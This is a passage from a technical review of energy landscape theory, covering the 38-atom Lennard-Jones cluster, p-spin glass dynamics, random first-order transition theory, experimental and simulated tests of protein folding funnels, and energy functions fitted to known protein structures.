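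A landscape can also have two funnels. The standard example is a cluster of 38 atoms that attract one another through the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple model of the forces between argon atoms. Energies are given in units of ε, the depth of the attraction between one pair. The lowest minimum, at −173.93ε, is a truncated octahedron with the cubic packing of a crystal. The lowest minimum with packing based on the icosahedron is at −173.25ε. In *The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster*, Doye, Miller and Wales (1999) found that the path with the lowest barrier between the two minima rises 3.54ε above the icosahedral one.

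The icosahedral funnel is much wider than the octahedral one, and its structures are more like those of the liquid cluster, so a cooling cluster nearly always enters it. The octahedron becomes the more probable structure only below a temperature of about 0.12ε/k_B. At that temperature the energy difference of 0.68ε balances the entropy difference, which is therefore about 5.6 k_B, equivalent to some 300 times as many states on the icosahedral side. The barrier is then about 30 times the thermal energy, and crossing it takes around 10¹³ times as long as a move without a barrier. In the terms used for proteins, the cluster's folding temperature lies below its glass temperature. Each funnel is smooth enough to guide the cluster to its own lowest point, so a smooth funnel does not guarantee that a system finds the global minimum.

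Graphs of this kind depend on accurate energies at the transition states. In *Global properties of the energy landscape*, Cărare, Thiemann and colleagues (2025) mapped the energy landscapes of six small molecules with quantum-chemical calculations and found 28 minima and 67 transition states. All the machine-learned energy functions they tested missed more than half of the transition states and produced stable structures that do not exist.

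### The spherical p-spin model

A large system has too many minima to list, but in some random models physicists can calculate how many there are at each energy. The most studied is the spherical p-spin model, the glass with which researchers later compared neural networks. In it the spins interact in groups of p. For p = 3 the energy is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼₖ sᵢ sⱼ sₖ,

where the sum runs over all groups of three spins and the J's are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance 3/N². Each spin can be any real number, and the only condition is that the squares of the N spins add up to N. A configuration is therefore a point on a sphere in N dimensions, and it can slide downhill continuously instead of flipping one spin at a time. With p = 2 the landscape has only two minima, which are mirror images. With p of 3 or more, the number of minima grows exponentially with N.

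At a stationary point the slope is zero in every direction along the sphere, and the curvatures decide whether the point is a minimum or a saddle. Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, show that these curvatures have two sources. With e as the energy per spin, the argument runs as follows:

- The random interactions contribute a random symmetric matrix. For large N its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along N − 1 perpendicular directions, spread between −√(2p(p − 1)) and +√(2p(p − 1)), with a density shaped like a semicircle.
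- The sphere adds the same amount, −pe, to every curvature. If e is negative, the energy would fall further if all the spins grew, and a sideways move along the sphere gives up some of that fall because the sphere bends inwards.
- The lowest curvature is therefore −pe − √(2p(p − 1)), which is zero at the threshold energy e_th = −√(2(p − 1)/p).

For p = 3, the threshold is −1.155 and the lowest energy on the landscape is about −1.172. The share of directions that lead downhill is the fraction of the semicircle's area that lies below zero.

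| Energy per spin (p = 3) | Range of curvatures | Share of directions that lead downhill |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.96 to 4.96 | 23% |
| −1.0 | −0.46 to 6.46 | 3% |
| −1.155 (threshold) | 0 to 6.93 | 0 |
| −1.17 | 0.05 to 6.97 | 0 |

A typical stationary point above the threshold is thus a saddle with many downhill directions, and one below it is a minimum. Barriers between the minima below the threshold grow in proportion to N. *Complexity of Energy Barriers in Mean-Field Glassy Systems* (2018) adds that the lowest pass out of such a minimum lies below the threshold, so a system can escape without climbing back to the threshold.

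Suppose the system starts from a random configuration, with e close to zero, and is suddenly cooled to a low temperature. At first it meets only saddles, and each has a way down. As it approaches the threshold, the downhill directions become fewer and shallower, so it slows down. To go lower it would have to reach one of the deep minima, but the barriers around them are too high to cross in any time that does not grow with N. At very low temperature the energy approaches −1.155, about 1.5% above the lowest possible value, and stays there.

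Cugliandolo and Kurchan, in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, derived this behaviour in 1993. They took N to infinity first and then solved the equations of motion for long times. Their solution also describes ageing, in which the system's behaviour depends on how long ago it was prepared. They followed the overlap C(t, t′) between the configuration at time t′ and the configuration at a later time t. If t − t′ is short compared with t′, the system moves as it would in equilibrium, and the overlap settles at a plateau q. Over longer times it decays as

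C(t, t′) = q (t′/t)^ν,

where ν lies between 0 and 1. Only the ratio of the two times matters. If ν were 0.5, the overlap would fall to half its plateau when t = 4t′. A system of age 100 would need another 300 units of time, and one of age 10,000 would need another 30,000. The system never settles in one place, since its overlap with any past configuration eventually falls to zero, but the older it is, the more slowly it moves on.

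For p = 3, the plateau value q satisfies q(1 − q)² = T²/3. Ageing sets in below a temperature T_d of about 0.61, where q is 0.5. At T = 0.3, q is 0.81. The fast vibrations have cooled to 0.3, but the slow rearrangements remain far from equilibrium and respond to a small outside force as though the temperature were about 1.25.

Thirty years later, Sellke (2023), in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics for Pure Spherical Spin Glasses*, proved the prediction about the energy. From any starting point, the system comes within a small distance of the threshold, or goes below it, in a time that does not depend on N. If the starting point is chosen independently of the J's, the system does not go below the threshold in any fixed time, once N is large enough. The two bounds meet as the temperature approaches zero. The proof requires some thermal noise, and Sellke could not extend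 it to purely downhill motion.

The threshold is less decisive when a model mixes interactions of different orders. Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi, in *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (2019), combined three-spin and four-spin interactions. When they cooled this system suddenly from a temperature not far above T_d, its energy fell below the threshold, which never happened with three-spin interactions alone. Kent-Dobias (2025), in *Very persistent random walkers reveal transitions in landscape topology*, explains that mixed models have exponentially many minima above the threshold and saddles below it, so the threshold does not sharply separate the two. He also reports that some of the evidence against the threshold may come from runs that had not yet reached their final energy.

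Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, calculated the final energies of mixed models that start from random configurations. The calculation rests on assumptions about how the slow motion is organised, which agree with numerical solutions so far. The usual threshold formula must be wrong for some mixtures, because it gives an energy lower than any known fast algorithm can reach. The corrected energies never fall below that limit, and simple downhill motion reaches it exactly if pairs and larger groups of spins interact in suitable proportions. Quenches therefore always stop at one sharply defined level in the pure model, but not in rough landscapes in general.

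### Random first-order transition theory

Theodore Kirkpatrick, Devarajan Thirumalai and Peter Wolynes proposed between 1987 and 1989 that real liquids share the physics of the p-spin models. These models have two special temperatures, T_d and the lower T_K. The main clue was that above T_d their equations of motion have the same form as mode-coupling theory, which physicists had developed separately for liquids. Below T_d, an exponentially large number of separate states exist, each able to trap the system. The configurational entropy of these states falls with cooling and reaches zero at T_K, where the overlap between two copies of the system jumps from zero to a finite value, as in a first-order transition, but without latent heat. The theory is therefore called random first-order transition theory, or RFOT.

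The p-spin models are mean-field models, in which every spin interacts with every other, so the barriers around a state are infinitely high when N is infinite. In a real liquid, a small region can rearrange on its own, so the whole liquid cannot stay trapped in a single state. Biroli and Bouchaud explain the consequence by imagining a cavity of radius R in d dimensions, with the molecules outside frozen in a typical arrangement and those inside free to move.

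- The inside can choose among about exp(ΣR^d) states, where Σ is the configurational entropy per unit volume. This favours change, with a free energy of TΣR^d.
- Only a few of these states fit the frozen boundary. All the others pay a mismatch cost of ΥR^θ, where Υ measures the strength of the mismatch and θ is no larger than d − 1.
- In a small cavity the mismatch cost is larger, and the boundary holds the inside in place. In a large one the entropy is larger, and the inside moves freely.
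- The two are equal at the size ℓ = (Υ/TΣ)^(1/(d−θ)).

The liquid is therefore a mosaic of regions of size ℓ, each locked by its neighbours. The theory assumes that a region must cross a barrier proportional to ℓ^ψ to rearrange. If the other quantities change little with temperature, the logarithm of the relaxation time is then proportional to 1/(TΣ^α), with α = ψ/(d − θ).

The original theory sets both θ and ψ to d/2, which gives α = 1. In three dimensions, halving Σ makes each region about 1.6 times as wide and doubles the barrier. A relaxation time of 10⁶ molecular vibrations then becomes 10¹² vibrations. The mismatch cost grows as R^1.5 rather than as the surface area, R², because, according to *Polyamorphism in Glassy Network Materials* (2026), the many states available near T_K soften the boundary between two regions. Simulations of the mismatch fit either power.

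Simulations support the equilibrium part of the theory. In simulated cavity experiments, ℓ grows as Σ falls in both two and three dimensions, with θ close to the predicted values of 1 and 1.5. In two dimensions, though, T_K was close to zero, so the ideal glass transition may not exist there. Laboratory evidence is less direct. If whole regions respond together to an electric field, certain nonlinear responses should grow as ℓ³ and ℓ⁶, and measurements agree with this.

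The link between ℓ and the relaxation time is much less secure. The strongest objection comes from the swap algorithm, which lets simulated particles of different sizes exchange places. Swaps don't change the equilibrium probabilities, and therefore don't change Σ or ℓ, but they can speed up relaxation by many orders of magnitude. If ℓ alone set the barriers, swaps should make little difference. Biroli and Bouchaud reply that swaps open extra directions of escape, so states that would trap the particles under ordinary motion are no longer stable, and barriers appear only at a lower temperature. This defence is reasonable, but it implies that the relaxation time depends on how the molecules can move as well as on the equilibrium landscape.

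Simulations also show that movement in one region triggers movement in the next, an effect called facilitation. In some rival theories, facilitation is the only cause of the slowing. Biroli and Bouchaud accept that the simplest version of RFOT leaves it out, and expect the final theory to combine RFOT with facilitation.

Pica Ciamarra (2026) summarises the evidence as of October 2026 in *The Glass Transition*. Measurements on molecular liquids favour an α of about 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 1, which implies that barriers grow more slowly with ℓ than the original theory assumed. With α = 0.5, halving Σ raises the barrier by only 41%. Extrapolating the fitted lines to zero barrier should give roughly the time of one molecular vibration, about 10⁻¹³ seconds, but the results range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²³ seconds, with a few shorter still. Pica Ciamarra does not treat either discrepancy as a refutation,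 since the extrapolation is long and some quantities assumed constant may vary. Nobody has measured Σ, ℓ and Υ independently in the same three-dimensional liquid, so even the balance that defines the mosaic has not been fully tested.

The rival theories also have problems. One version of facilitation predicts that the logarithm of the relaxation time follows a parabola in 1/T, and this fits more than fifty liquids. In two simulated liquids, however, the curve became straight at low temperature, and the activation energy stayed constant while the relaxation time grew by a factor of about 100 in one liquid and 10,000 in the other. Elastic theories, in which a colder liquid is stiffer and therefore harder to rearrange, also fit the relaxation times. But in the one simulated liquid where researchers could compare the barriers directly, two versions gave barriers that grew too slowly or too fast.

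A more direct method did better in that same liquid. Researchers located small local rearrangements around its inherent structures and measured the energy each one needed. As the liquid cooled, the lower end of these energies rose by the same amount as the activation barrier, with no adjustable parameter. The result covers essentially one model liquid and gives only the change in the barrier's height. Pica Ciamarra adds that different liquids may slow down for different reasons, in which case no single theory of the glass transition would be correct for all of them.

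## Tests of the funnel by simulation and experiment, 1995 to 2026

Since 1995, protein chemists have tested two claims that researchers associate with the funnel, that natural proteins have few deep traps and that each protein can fold by many routes. The evidence for the first is good for small proteins, but the second remains in dispute. Chemists can replace a single amino acid, measure how fast the new chain folds, and compare the result with a simulation. This comes close to altering one interaction at a time. Theories of the glass transition are hard to tell apart partly because nobody can do the same in a liquid.

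### Models with only native contacts

Miller and Wales removed the traps from their 46-bead chain by keeping only the native attractions, which made it a Gō-type model. The native structure is built into such a model, so its folding is no evidence for the theory. The useful test is to compare the order in which parts of the structure form in the model with the order observed in experiments. If the two match, the missing non-native attractions cannot matter much to that order, as the principle of minimal frustration implies.

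Experimenters infer the order in which native contacts form mainly from φ-values. They mutate one amino acid and measure how much stability the native state loses, ΔΔG, and how much the folding barrier rises, ΔΔG‡. The ratio φ = ΔΔG‡/ΔΔG is 1 if the side chain already has its native contacts at the top of the barrier, and 0 if it has none. If a mutation destabilizes the native state by 1 kilocalorie per mole, folding slows about fivefold when φ is 1 but only 1.7-fold when φ is 0.3.

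Best, Hummer and Eaton (2013), in *Native contacts determine protein folding mechanisms in atomistic simulations*, credit Gō-type models with predicting φ-values, protein–protein binding, and some kinds of misfolding in multidomain proteins. Schafer, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *Discrete Kinetic Models from Funneled Energy Landscape Simulations*, report that the models predict folding rates better if contacts strengthen one another slightly. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that pairwise contacts alone give too low a folding barrier.

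Proteins with the same overall shape can fold by different routes. Proteins G and L both consist of a helix packed against two hairpins, but protein G starts folding at one hairpin and protein L at the other. Nickson, Wensley and Clarke (2013), in *Take home lessons from studies of related proteins*, describe a redesigned protein G that starts folding at the same hairpin as protein L. Yang and Sze (2008), in *Predicting protein folding pathways at the mesoscopic level*, used a native-contact model to show that the finer details of the native contacts can be enough to distinguish proteins G and L.

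Some proteins do need non-native contacts. One enzyme, a carbamoyltransferase, is knotted in its native structure. Its chain never formed the knot in simulations that ignored non-native interactions, but formed it in a substantial proportion of runs when researchers added them. Schafer and colleagues name another exception, the bacterial protein Im7, in which specific non-native contacts visibly affect folding.

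### Simulations with every atom

All-atom simulations can test whether non-native contacts are unimportant, as Gō-type models assume. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research reported simulations of more than ten small proteins and the water around them, run on Anton, a computer the company built for such work. The runs lasted up to about a millisecond, long enough for the chains to fold and unfold repeatedly. The energy function was the same for every protein and had no native state built into it. The team reported that most of the proteins folded by a single dominant route, and that the parts of the native structure that formed first were usually those that appeared most often in the unfolded chain.

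Best and colleagues used these simulations to ask which contacts determine the route. They examined transition paths, the short stretches in which a chain crosses directly between the unfolded and folded states. Suppose a chain in a given shape has probability p of reaching the folded state before the unfolded one. In equilibrium the motion looks the same run backwards, so p is also the probability that the chain came from the folded state. The probability that it came from one state and will go to the other, and so is on a transition path, is 2p(1 − p). This is greatest when p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2.

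They then calculated this probability for each value of Q, the fraction of native contacts, using Bayes' theorem:

P(path | Q) = P(Q | path) P(path) / P(Q).

If Q were a poor measure of progress, shapes at the top of the barrier would have the same Q as many shapes that were not crossing it, and the result would be far below 1/2. In the nine proteins with a barrier and at least 20 amino acids, the result peaked near 1/2. The peak for a variant of protein G was 0.45, close to the 0.46 from a Gō-type model of protein G. Q is often a worse measure for chains on a lattice. Best and colleagues suggest that these chains have so few possible moves that one with many native contacts may still be far from folded.

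A good score for Q does not rule out that particular non-native contacts also help folding. Best and colleagues therefore compared how long each contact lasted on transition paths and in the unfolded state. Native contacts tended to last longer on the paths, while non-native contacts lasted equally long in both, apart from a few next to native ones. A second test, which measured how well each contact predicted that the chain was on a path, gave the same result. The few exceptions also appeared in a Gō-type model whose non-native interactions are purely repulsive, so geometry alone can explain them.

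By contrast, the transition paths of the designed protein α3D, a bundle of three helices, included shapes in which the helices had docked slightly out of line. The sequence of each helix repeats, so a shifted helix still fits fairly well. The designers chose the sequence for stability and did not select against wrong arrangements, whereas evolution may have done so in natural proteins.

These results support minimal frustration for small proteins, with two reservations. The simulations may have made the unfolded chains too orderly. Rose (2021), in *Protein folding*, cites a comparison with experiment that found too many hydrogen bonds within even the most expanded chains. Choosing fast folders could also favour smooth landscapes. Best and colleagues reply that the unfolded chains had plenty of opportunity to form wrong contacts because they were compact, usually no more than about 10% wider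 than the native state. Deeper traps do appear in atomistic simulations of other cases. In *Non-native entanglement protein misfolding observed in all-atom simulations*, Vu, Sitarik and colleagues (2025) observed misfolding through wrongly entangled chains, with support from experimental structures.

### Measuring roughness

Non-native contacts can slow a chain without changing its route. Robert Zwanzig worked out the size of this effect in 1988 for a particle diffusing over a smooth slope covered in small random bumps. If U is the height of the bumps, the bumps reduce the diffusion constant D to

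D* = D / (⟨exp(U/k_BT)⟩ ⟨exp(−U/k_BT)⟩),

where the brackets are averages along the slope. The first average reflects the time spent climbing peaks and the second the time spent in hollows. If the heights follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ε, each average is exp(ε²/2(k_BT)²), which gives

D* = D exp[−(ε/k_BT)²].

Bumps of 1 k_BT slow the motion 2.7-fold, bumps of 2 k_BT 55-fold and bumps of 3 k_BT about 8,000-fold. The exponent has the same form as in Bryngelson and Wolynes's escape time, but ε, the size of the bumps along one coordinate, is generally smaller than their ΔE, the spread of energies over all compact shapes. For the chain of 60 amino acids at 1.6 T_g, ΔE is about 4.4 k_BT.

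Experimenters look for roughness by changing the viscosity of the solution. If only friction with the water slowed the chain, doubling the viscosity would halve the folding rate. A chain that also has to break and re-form its own contacts has internal friction, and its rate changes less. In 2010, Beth Wensley, Jane Clarke and colleagues applied this test to R15, R16 and R17, three neighbouring domains of the protein spectrin. All three are three-helix bundles with nearly the same structure and stability, but R15 folds about 3,000 times as fast as the others. The folding rates of R16 and R17 depended much less on viscosity than R15's did, and the team traced this difference to the cores of the domains. If R15's landscape were smooth and roughness alone explained the 3,000-fold gap in rates, Zwanzig's formula would give an ε of about 2.8 k_BT for R16 and R17.

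Nickson and colleagues suggest that the helices of R16 and R17 form early and then search for the correct way to dock. Each helix has eight to ten turns, so they can dock slightly wrong in many ways, much as in the simulations of α3D. In 2015 Hoi Sung Chung, William Eaton and colleagues found a related effect in α3D. They timed individual transition paths by single-molecule fluorescence and compared them with atomistic simulations. Non-native bonds between charged side chains on different helices slowed the motion.

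All of this evidence concerns bundles of helices, which can slide along one another. The spectrin estimate of ε also relies on the assumption that roughness causes the entire difference in speed, so even a small difference in barrier height would change it. Still, the experiments show that R16 and R17 fold reliably despite substantial frustration.

### Folding without a barrier

If a chain loses energy and entropy in step as it folds, the barrier should vanish and the chain should fold downhill, as in the type 0 scenario. According to *Downhill protein folding* (2005), researchers have redesigned proteins to fold this way, which confirms one of the theory's main predictions. A mutant of the λ-repressor, a protein that controls genes in a virus, switches from downhill to two-state folding when the temperature or solvent changes. Natural proteins usually keep a small barrier, perhaps because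 it helps them avoid aggregation or carry out their function.

The disputed case is BBL, a natural domain of about 40 amino acids from an *E. coli* enzyme. Different probes should give the same melting temperature for a two-state protein, but in 2002 Victor Muñoz's group found that they gave different values for BBL. In 2006 the group followed individual atoms by nuclear magnetic resonance and found a wide spread of melting temperatures, as expected if the whole population loosened gradually.

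Alan Fersht's group argued that BBL and related domains fold over an ordinary barrier. Sadqi, Fushman and Muñoz (2007) defended the atom-by-atom analysis in a published reply. The dispute is hard to settle partly because a smooth S-shaped melting curve fits the two-state formula whether or not a barrier exists, so the usual analysis assumes the barrier it should test for. Later simulations suggested that BBL's barrier disappears in acid, in which case both groups could be right about different conditions. The theory allows either outcome because the barrier is a small difference between two large quantities. Downhill folding therefore shows that the theory's account of barriers is possible, but results from BBL alone could not refute that account.

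### Foldons and fixed pathways

The strongest objection to the idea that a protein folds by many routes comes from hydrogen exchange experiments. Nearly every amino acid has a backbone hydrogen that swaps with hydrogen from the water unless a hydrogen bond protects it. In a pulse-labelling experiment, researchers replace these hydrogens with deuterium, a heavier form, while the protein is unfolded. They start the folding and, after a chosen time, give a brief pulse that puts ordinary hydrogen back wherever the chain is still unprotected. They then cut the protein into fragments and weigh them. Fragments that folded before the pulse are heavier because they kept their deuterium.

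In early experiments, cytochrome c seemed to fold by many routes. About half the molecules formed the helices at the two ends of the chain within 12 milliseconds, while the others formed them later. Englander and Mayne (2014), in *The nature of protein folding pathways*, attribute the difference to the method. The protein had clumped together at the high concentrations used, and the partly folded molecules reopened about 12 times a second. During the 50-millisecond pulse, a molecule had about a 45% probability (1 − exp(−12 × 0.05)) of opening at least once and losing its label. With a 10-millisecond pulse, this probability falls to about 11%.

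Using shorter pulses and far more dilute protein, they found that all the cytochrome c molecules formed the two end helices in one early step. Ribonuclease H, an enzyme of 155 amino acids, folded in a definite order. One helix and one strand formed first, then a neighbouring helix and strand, then two more helices, and finally the ends of the chain. Maltose-binding protein, with 370 amino acids, first collapsed into a disordered globule. The whole population then formed the same native-like intermediate, with a time constant of 7 seconds, although such a globule might have been expected to fold in many ways. Less than 5% of the molecules could have taken any other route.

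Englander and Mayne call these units foldons. Each has about 20 amino acids that fold and unfold together. They argue that each foldon forms by a random search and then guides the next one into place. This is plausible because trying every shape of 20 amino acids takes only about a microsecond at the rate that Bryngelson and colleagues assumed for Levinthal's search. Chains that appear to follow different routes may be on the same route, with some delayed by an optional error, such as a proline in the wrong form.

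Eaton and Wolynes argued the opposite in *Theory, Simulations, and Experiments Show That Proteins Fold by Multiple Pathways* (2017). *Dissecting Multiple Pathways in the Relaxation Dynamics* (2021) summarises the case from simulation. No two atomistic trajectories are identical, and analyses that group similar shapes still find several routes on both sides of the barrier. But the number of routes depends on how finely one groups the shapes. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues could describe a single dominant route because they followed the order in which whole pieces of structure formed.

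The 5% limit is also less restrictive than it sounds. If two routes differ only in barrier height, 95% of the molecules take the lower one when the difference is ln 19, or about 2.9, k_BT. That is about 1.8 kilocalories per mole at room temperature, and one mutation can change a barrier by that much. Myotrophin, a protein made of similar repeated units, normally starts folding at one end. When researchers weakened that end with a mutation, folding started at the other. A single mutation also removes the intermediate of ribonuclease H, one of the main examples of a foldon pathway. Other proteins have routes that are harder to change. Chymotrypsin inhibitor 2 kept the same folding nucleus after point mutations, rearrangement of its chain and even cutting the chain in two.

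Schafer and colleagues showed that foldons can arise on a funnelled landscape. They simulated a protein with four nearly identical repeats, using a Gō-type model in which all native contacts have the same strength. They treated each repeat as a foldon that is either folded (1) or unfolded (0), which gives 2⁴ = 16 states, and only one repeat can change at a time. Every step that lowers the free energy has rate k₀, and a step that raises it by ΔF has rate k₀ exp(−ΔF/k_BT). Folding began with the third repeat (state 0010) and continued by several competing routes. Under unfolding conditions, a single route dominated.

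The model has no non-native attractions, so the preferred order comes entirely from the native structure. This weakens the link that the 1995 synthesis made between distinct pathways and glassy, slow folding, because a chain can fold mainly by one route without having traps on the others. Englander and Mayne conclude, less favourably, that the funnel drawing is compatible with any realistic scenario, even a single pathway. They are right about the drawing, but the theory behind it leads to testable predictions, such as T_f being above T_g, and a fixed order of folding does not contradict them.

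### Do many routes mean many traps?

Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) call the dispute unresolved in *How Do Proteins Fold?* and give a further argument against the funnel. They argue that a shape can have low free energy but few native contacts, so a chain that can move downhill by many routes should often end up in such a shape. They conclude that many routes imply a lot of frustration, and that most routes would lead to traps.

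This is a fair description of a random chain, but a minimally frustrated chain by definition has few such shapes. For the chain of 60 amino acids with T_f/T_g = 1.6, even the lowest misfolded shape lies 3.4 k_BT above the native state at the folding temperature. Trapping depends on how rough the landscape is relative to its slope, regardless of the number of routes. In the theory, more trapping even tends to go with fewer routes, since a glassy chain has few available.

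The argument does refute a stronger claim, that every downhill step brings a chain closer to its native state. In the theory, this holds only on average. The theory also assumes minimal frustration rather than proving it for each protein, so experiments must determine how large the remaining traps are. Work on small proteins suggests the traps are usually minor, but the spectrin domains show that they can matter.

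Bustamante and colleagues also cite circular permutation, in which chemists join the two ends of a protein and cut the chain somewhere else. Many proteins still reach the same native state. Foldons that survive the cut would explain this, but so would a funnel, because the rearranged chain keeps nearly all its native contacts. Nickson and colleagues report that permuted versions of the ribosomal protein S6 had a different part of their structure formed at the top of the folding barrier, which fits a change of route better than a fixed order of folding.

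### Hydrogen bonds and a misfolded start

George Rose objects that landscape theory gives too much weight to attractions between side chains and too little to the shapes that a chain cannot adopt. A backbone group that loses its hydrogen bond to water and finds no partner inside the protein destabilizes the protein by about 5 kilocalories per mole, as much as the total stability of many proteins. Only helices and strands can provide hydrogen bonds for all of these groups over a long stretch without atoms colliding. A domain with ten such segments, each a helix or a strand, has about 2¹⁰, or 1,000, basic arrangements, and Rose estimates that no more than about 10,000 folds exist for a single domain. With so few possibilities, he argues, frustration and Levinthal's paradox largely disappear.

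A smaller set of shapes would shorten the search. Trying ten thousand shapes at 10 nanoseconds each would take only a tenth of a millisecond. But the sequence would still have to make one fold clearly more stable than the other 9,999, and the stability gap measures this difference. Rose accepts that side chains select the fold, so his proposal reduces the number of competing folds but still requires minimal frustration.

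The evidence for a penalty strong enough to exclude shapes is also mixed. Rose examined 110 high-precision crystal structures and found that 9.2% of amino acids had a backbone group with no hydrogen-bond partner. At 5 kilocalories per mole each, the penalty for a protein of 100 amino acids would total about 46 kilocalories per mole, several times the protein's stability. Rose concludes that the structures contain refinement errors. If the structures are correct, the penalty must be much smaller than he assumes.

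TIM barrels, a common family of enzymes with eight strands surrounded by eight helices, pose problems for both the funnel and the foldon model. Jain, Muneeruddin and colleagues (2021), in *A conserved folding nucleus sculpts the free energy landscape*, studied one such enzyme from a heat-loving bacterium. Its chain collapses in less than a millisecond into a misfolded intermediate, which must at least partly unfold before productive folding can begin. The slowest step then takes about 74 seconds.

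The chain strongly favours the fourth of its eight similar units as a starting point, whereas in the simplest picture of a funnel all eight would be equally good. The theory allows this preference because the units have different sequences. A misfolded start is harder to reconcile with a perfect funnel, and a Gō-type model could not reproduce it. It also conflicts with a foldon pathway that adds one native piece after another. Jain and colleagues suggest that the fourth strand first forms a helix and pairs with the helix next to it, but this is a conjecture because the protein clumped together under the conditions needed to check it.

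Folding starts similarly in the corresponding enzyme from an archaeon, whose lineage separated from that of bacteria about 4 billion years ago. Across 6,807 related sequences, the fourth strand is the most water-repelling. Evolution has therefore kept a feature that leads to misfolding. The misfolding may do the cell little harm, since the chain escapes within seconds, while a ribosome needs 11 to 44 seconds to make a protein of this length. A helix may also keep the strand from sticking to other chains.

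### Observations that could settle the dispute

Hydrogen exchange averages over many molecules that do not fold at the same time. Bustamante and colleagues point out that an apparent intermediate could therefore be a shift in the unfolded population rather than a distinct state. They propose following single molecules held between two beads in laser beams, where the force jumps whenever part of the chain folds or unfolds. Earlier experiments of this kind on calmodulin, a protein with four calcium-binding units, found several partly folded states and a misfolded one. But calmodulin has two separate halves, so these experiments reveal little about the order of folding within a single domain.

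The most direct test would be to watch one molecule of ribonuclease H fold repeatedly and identify each intermediate. The same order in every run would support the foldon model, and a mixture of orders would support several routes. If at least 5% of folding events took a different route, observing 60 events would give a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one. Experimenters would also need to vary the pulling force, because it can change the route.

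Force can also reveal parallel routes. Along a single route with a fixed barrier position, the logarithm of the unfolding rate rises linearly with force. With two routes, the total rate is a sum of two exponentials, and its logarithm curves upwards where the second route overtakes the first. In *Reply to Alberti*, Zhuravlev, Hinczewski and colleagues (2025) restate their proof that such curvature requires a landscape with more than one dimension. The SH3 domain of the enzyme Src switches routes in this way as force increases. In *Single-molecule chemo-mechanical unfolding reveals multiple transition state barriers*, Guinn, Jagannathan and Marqusee (2015) combined force, denaturant and mutations and also found several unfolding routes in a small two-state protein. These experiments measure unfolding under tension, so they do not settle how a free chain folds.

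A second test is to weaken the foldon that normally forms first. If later foldons depend on it, folding should slow or stop while the order stays the same. If other routes are available, another part of the protein should fold first instead, as happened in myotrophin. The result may differ between proteins, since chymotrypsin inhibitor 2 appears to start folding in only one way.

Neither test would show how the chain crosses the barrier. *When fast is better* (2016) estimates that a crossing takes a few microseconds. To see one directly, an instrument would have to follow a single molecule at atomic resolution, in steps shorter than a microsecond, for long enough to catch this rare event.

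## Energy functions learned from known protein structures, 1989 to 2026

Most tests of the folding funnel start from a protein whose native state is already known. Since 1989 researchers have also used the theory to predict the native state of a new sequence. A Gō-type model cannot do this because it has one native structure built into it. Prediction requires an energy function that works for any sequence, which researchers fit to experimentally solved structures.

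### Known structures as memories

Mark Friedrichs and Peter Wolynes based the first such function on the Hopfield network, which stores patterns as energy minima. In their associative-memory model of 1989, the stored patterns are known protein structures, called memories. The program first lines up the new sequence with the sequence of each memory, so that a pair of amino acids in the new chain has a matching pair in the memory. Apart from terms that keep the backbone realistic, the energy is

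E = −Σ γ exp[−(r − r_μ)²/2σ²],

where the sum runs over all pairs and all memories μ. Here r is the distance between the two amino acids in the chain's current shape, r_μ is the distance between the matching pair in the memory, and γ is a weight that is larger when the two pairs are chemically alike. In a later version, described by Prentiss, Zong and colleagues, in *Protein Structure Prediction*, σ is about 1.4 ångströms (0.14 nanometres) for amino acids ten places apart. Such a pair contributes the full energy −γ at exactly the memory's distance, 37% of it when the distance is off by 2 ångströms, and almost nothing when it is off by 5.

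Each memory alone would give the chain a funnel leading to that memory's shape. If the memories that best match the sequence have similar structures, their funnels add up to one deep funnel. If their structures differ, the landscape is frustrated, like that of a Hopfield network storing too many patterns. In a Hopfield network the starting state determines which pattern the network recalls, whereas here the sequence does, through the weights.

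Schafer, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Learning To Fold Proteins Using Energy Landscape Theory*, review the early results. In 1989 the model predicted the structure of rubredoxin, a small iron-containing protein, using 80 stored protein structures, called memories. Only one came from a relative of rubredoxin, and its sequence differed at half the positions. The model retrieved a stored structure from an imperfectly matching sequence, a method that fails when there are too many memories. Some later versions did more than retrieve stored structures. In 1998, the structure predicted for a calcium-binding protein was closer to the true one than any related structure among the memories. That result depended on how the model grouped similar amino acids, and weights based on intuition about which ones are alike were not good enough.

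### Fitting the weights

Richard Goldstein, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and Peter Wolynes found a systematic way to choose the weights in 1992. Evolution has selected sequences with a high ratio of folding temperature to glass temperature, T_f/T_g. They reasoned that a good energy function should give real proteins a high ratio too, and therefore chose the weights that maximise it. The method needs a set of proteins with known structures and, for each of them, a set of decoys, which are compact misfolded shapes. The derivation is short if the energy is linear in its weights:

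- Write the energy of a shape as E = Σ γᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ measures how much of interaction i the shape contains and γᵢ is the weight to be found.
- The depth of the native state below the average decoy is δE = Σ Aᵢγᵢ, where Aᵢ is the average of φᵢ over the decoys minus its value in the native state.
- The roughness is given by ΔE² = Σ γᵢBᵢⱼγⱼ, where Bᵢⱼ is the covariance of φᵢ and φⱼ over the decoys.
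- For a given number of compact shapes, T_f/T_g rises with δE/ΔE, so it is enough to maximise that ratio. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves it unchanged.
- Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives A = (δE/ΔE²)Bγ. The best weights are therefore γ = B⁻¹A, up to a constant factor.

If the interactions vary independently among the decoys, each interaction's weight is its surplus in the native state divided by its variance. Fisher's linear discriminant, which statisticians use to separate two groups of measurements, has the same form.

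An invented example uses the chain of 60 amino acids from earlier sections, with an entropy S₀ of 24.3 and an energy with two terms, one for hydrophobic contacts and one for backbone hydrogen bonds. The native state has 45 contacts and 32 bonds. The decoys average 30 contacts, with a standard deviation of 3, and 20 bonds, with a standard deviation of 2. Each φ is minus the number of contacts or bonds, so A is (15, 12). If the two numbers vary independently, the best weights are 15/9 = 1.67 and 12/4 = 3, a ratio of 1 to 1.8.

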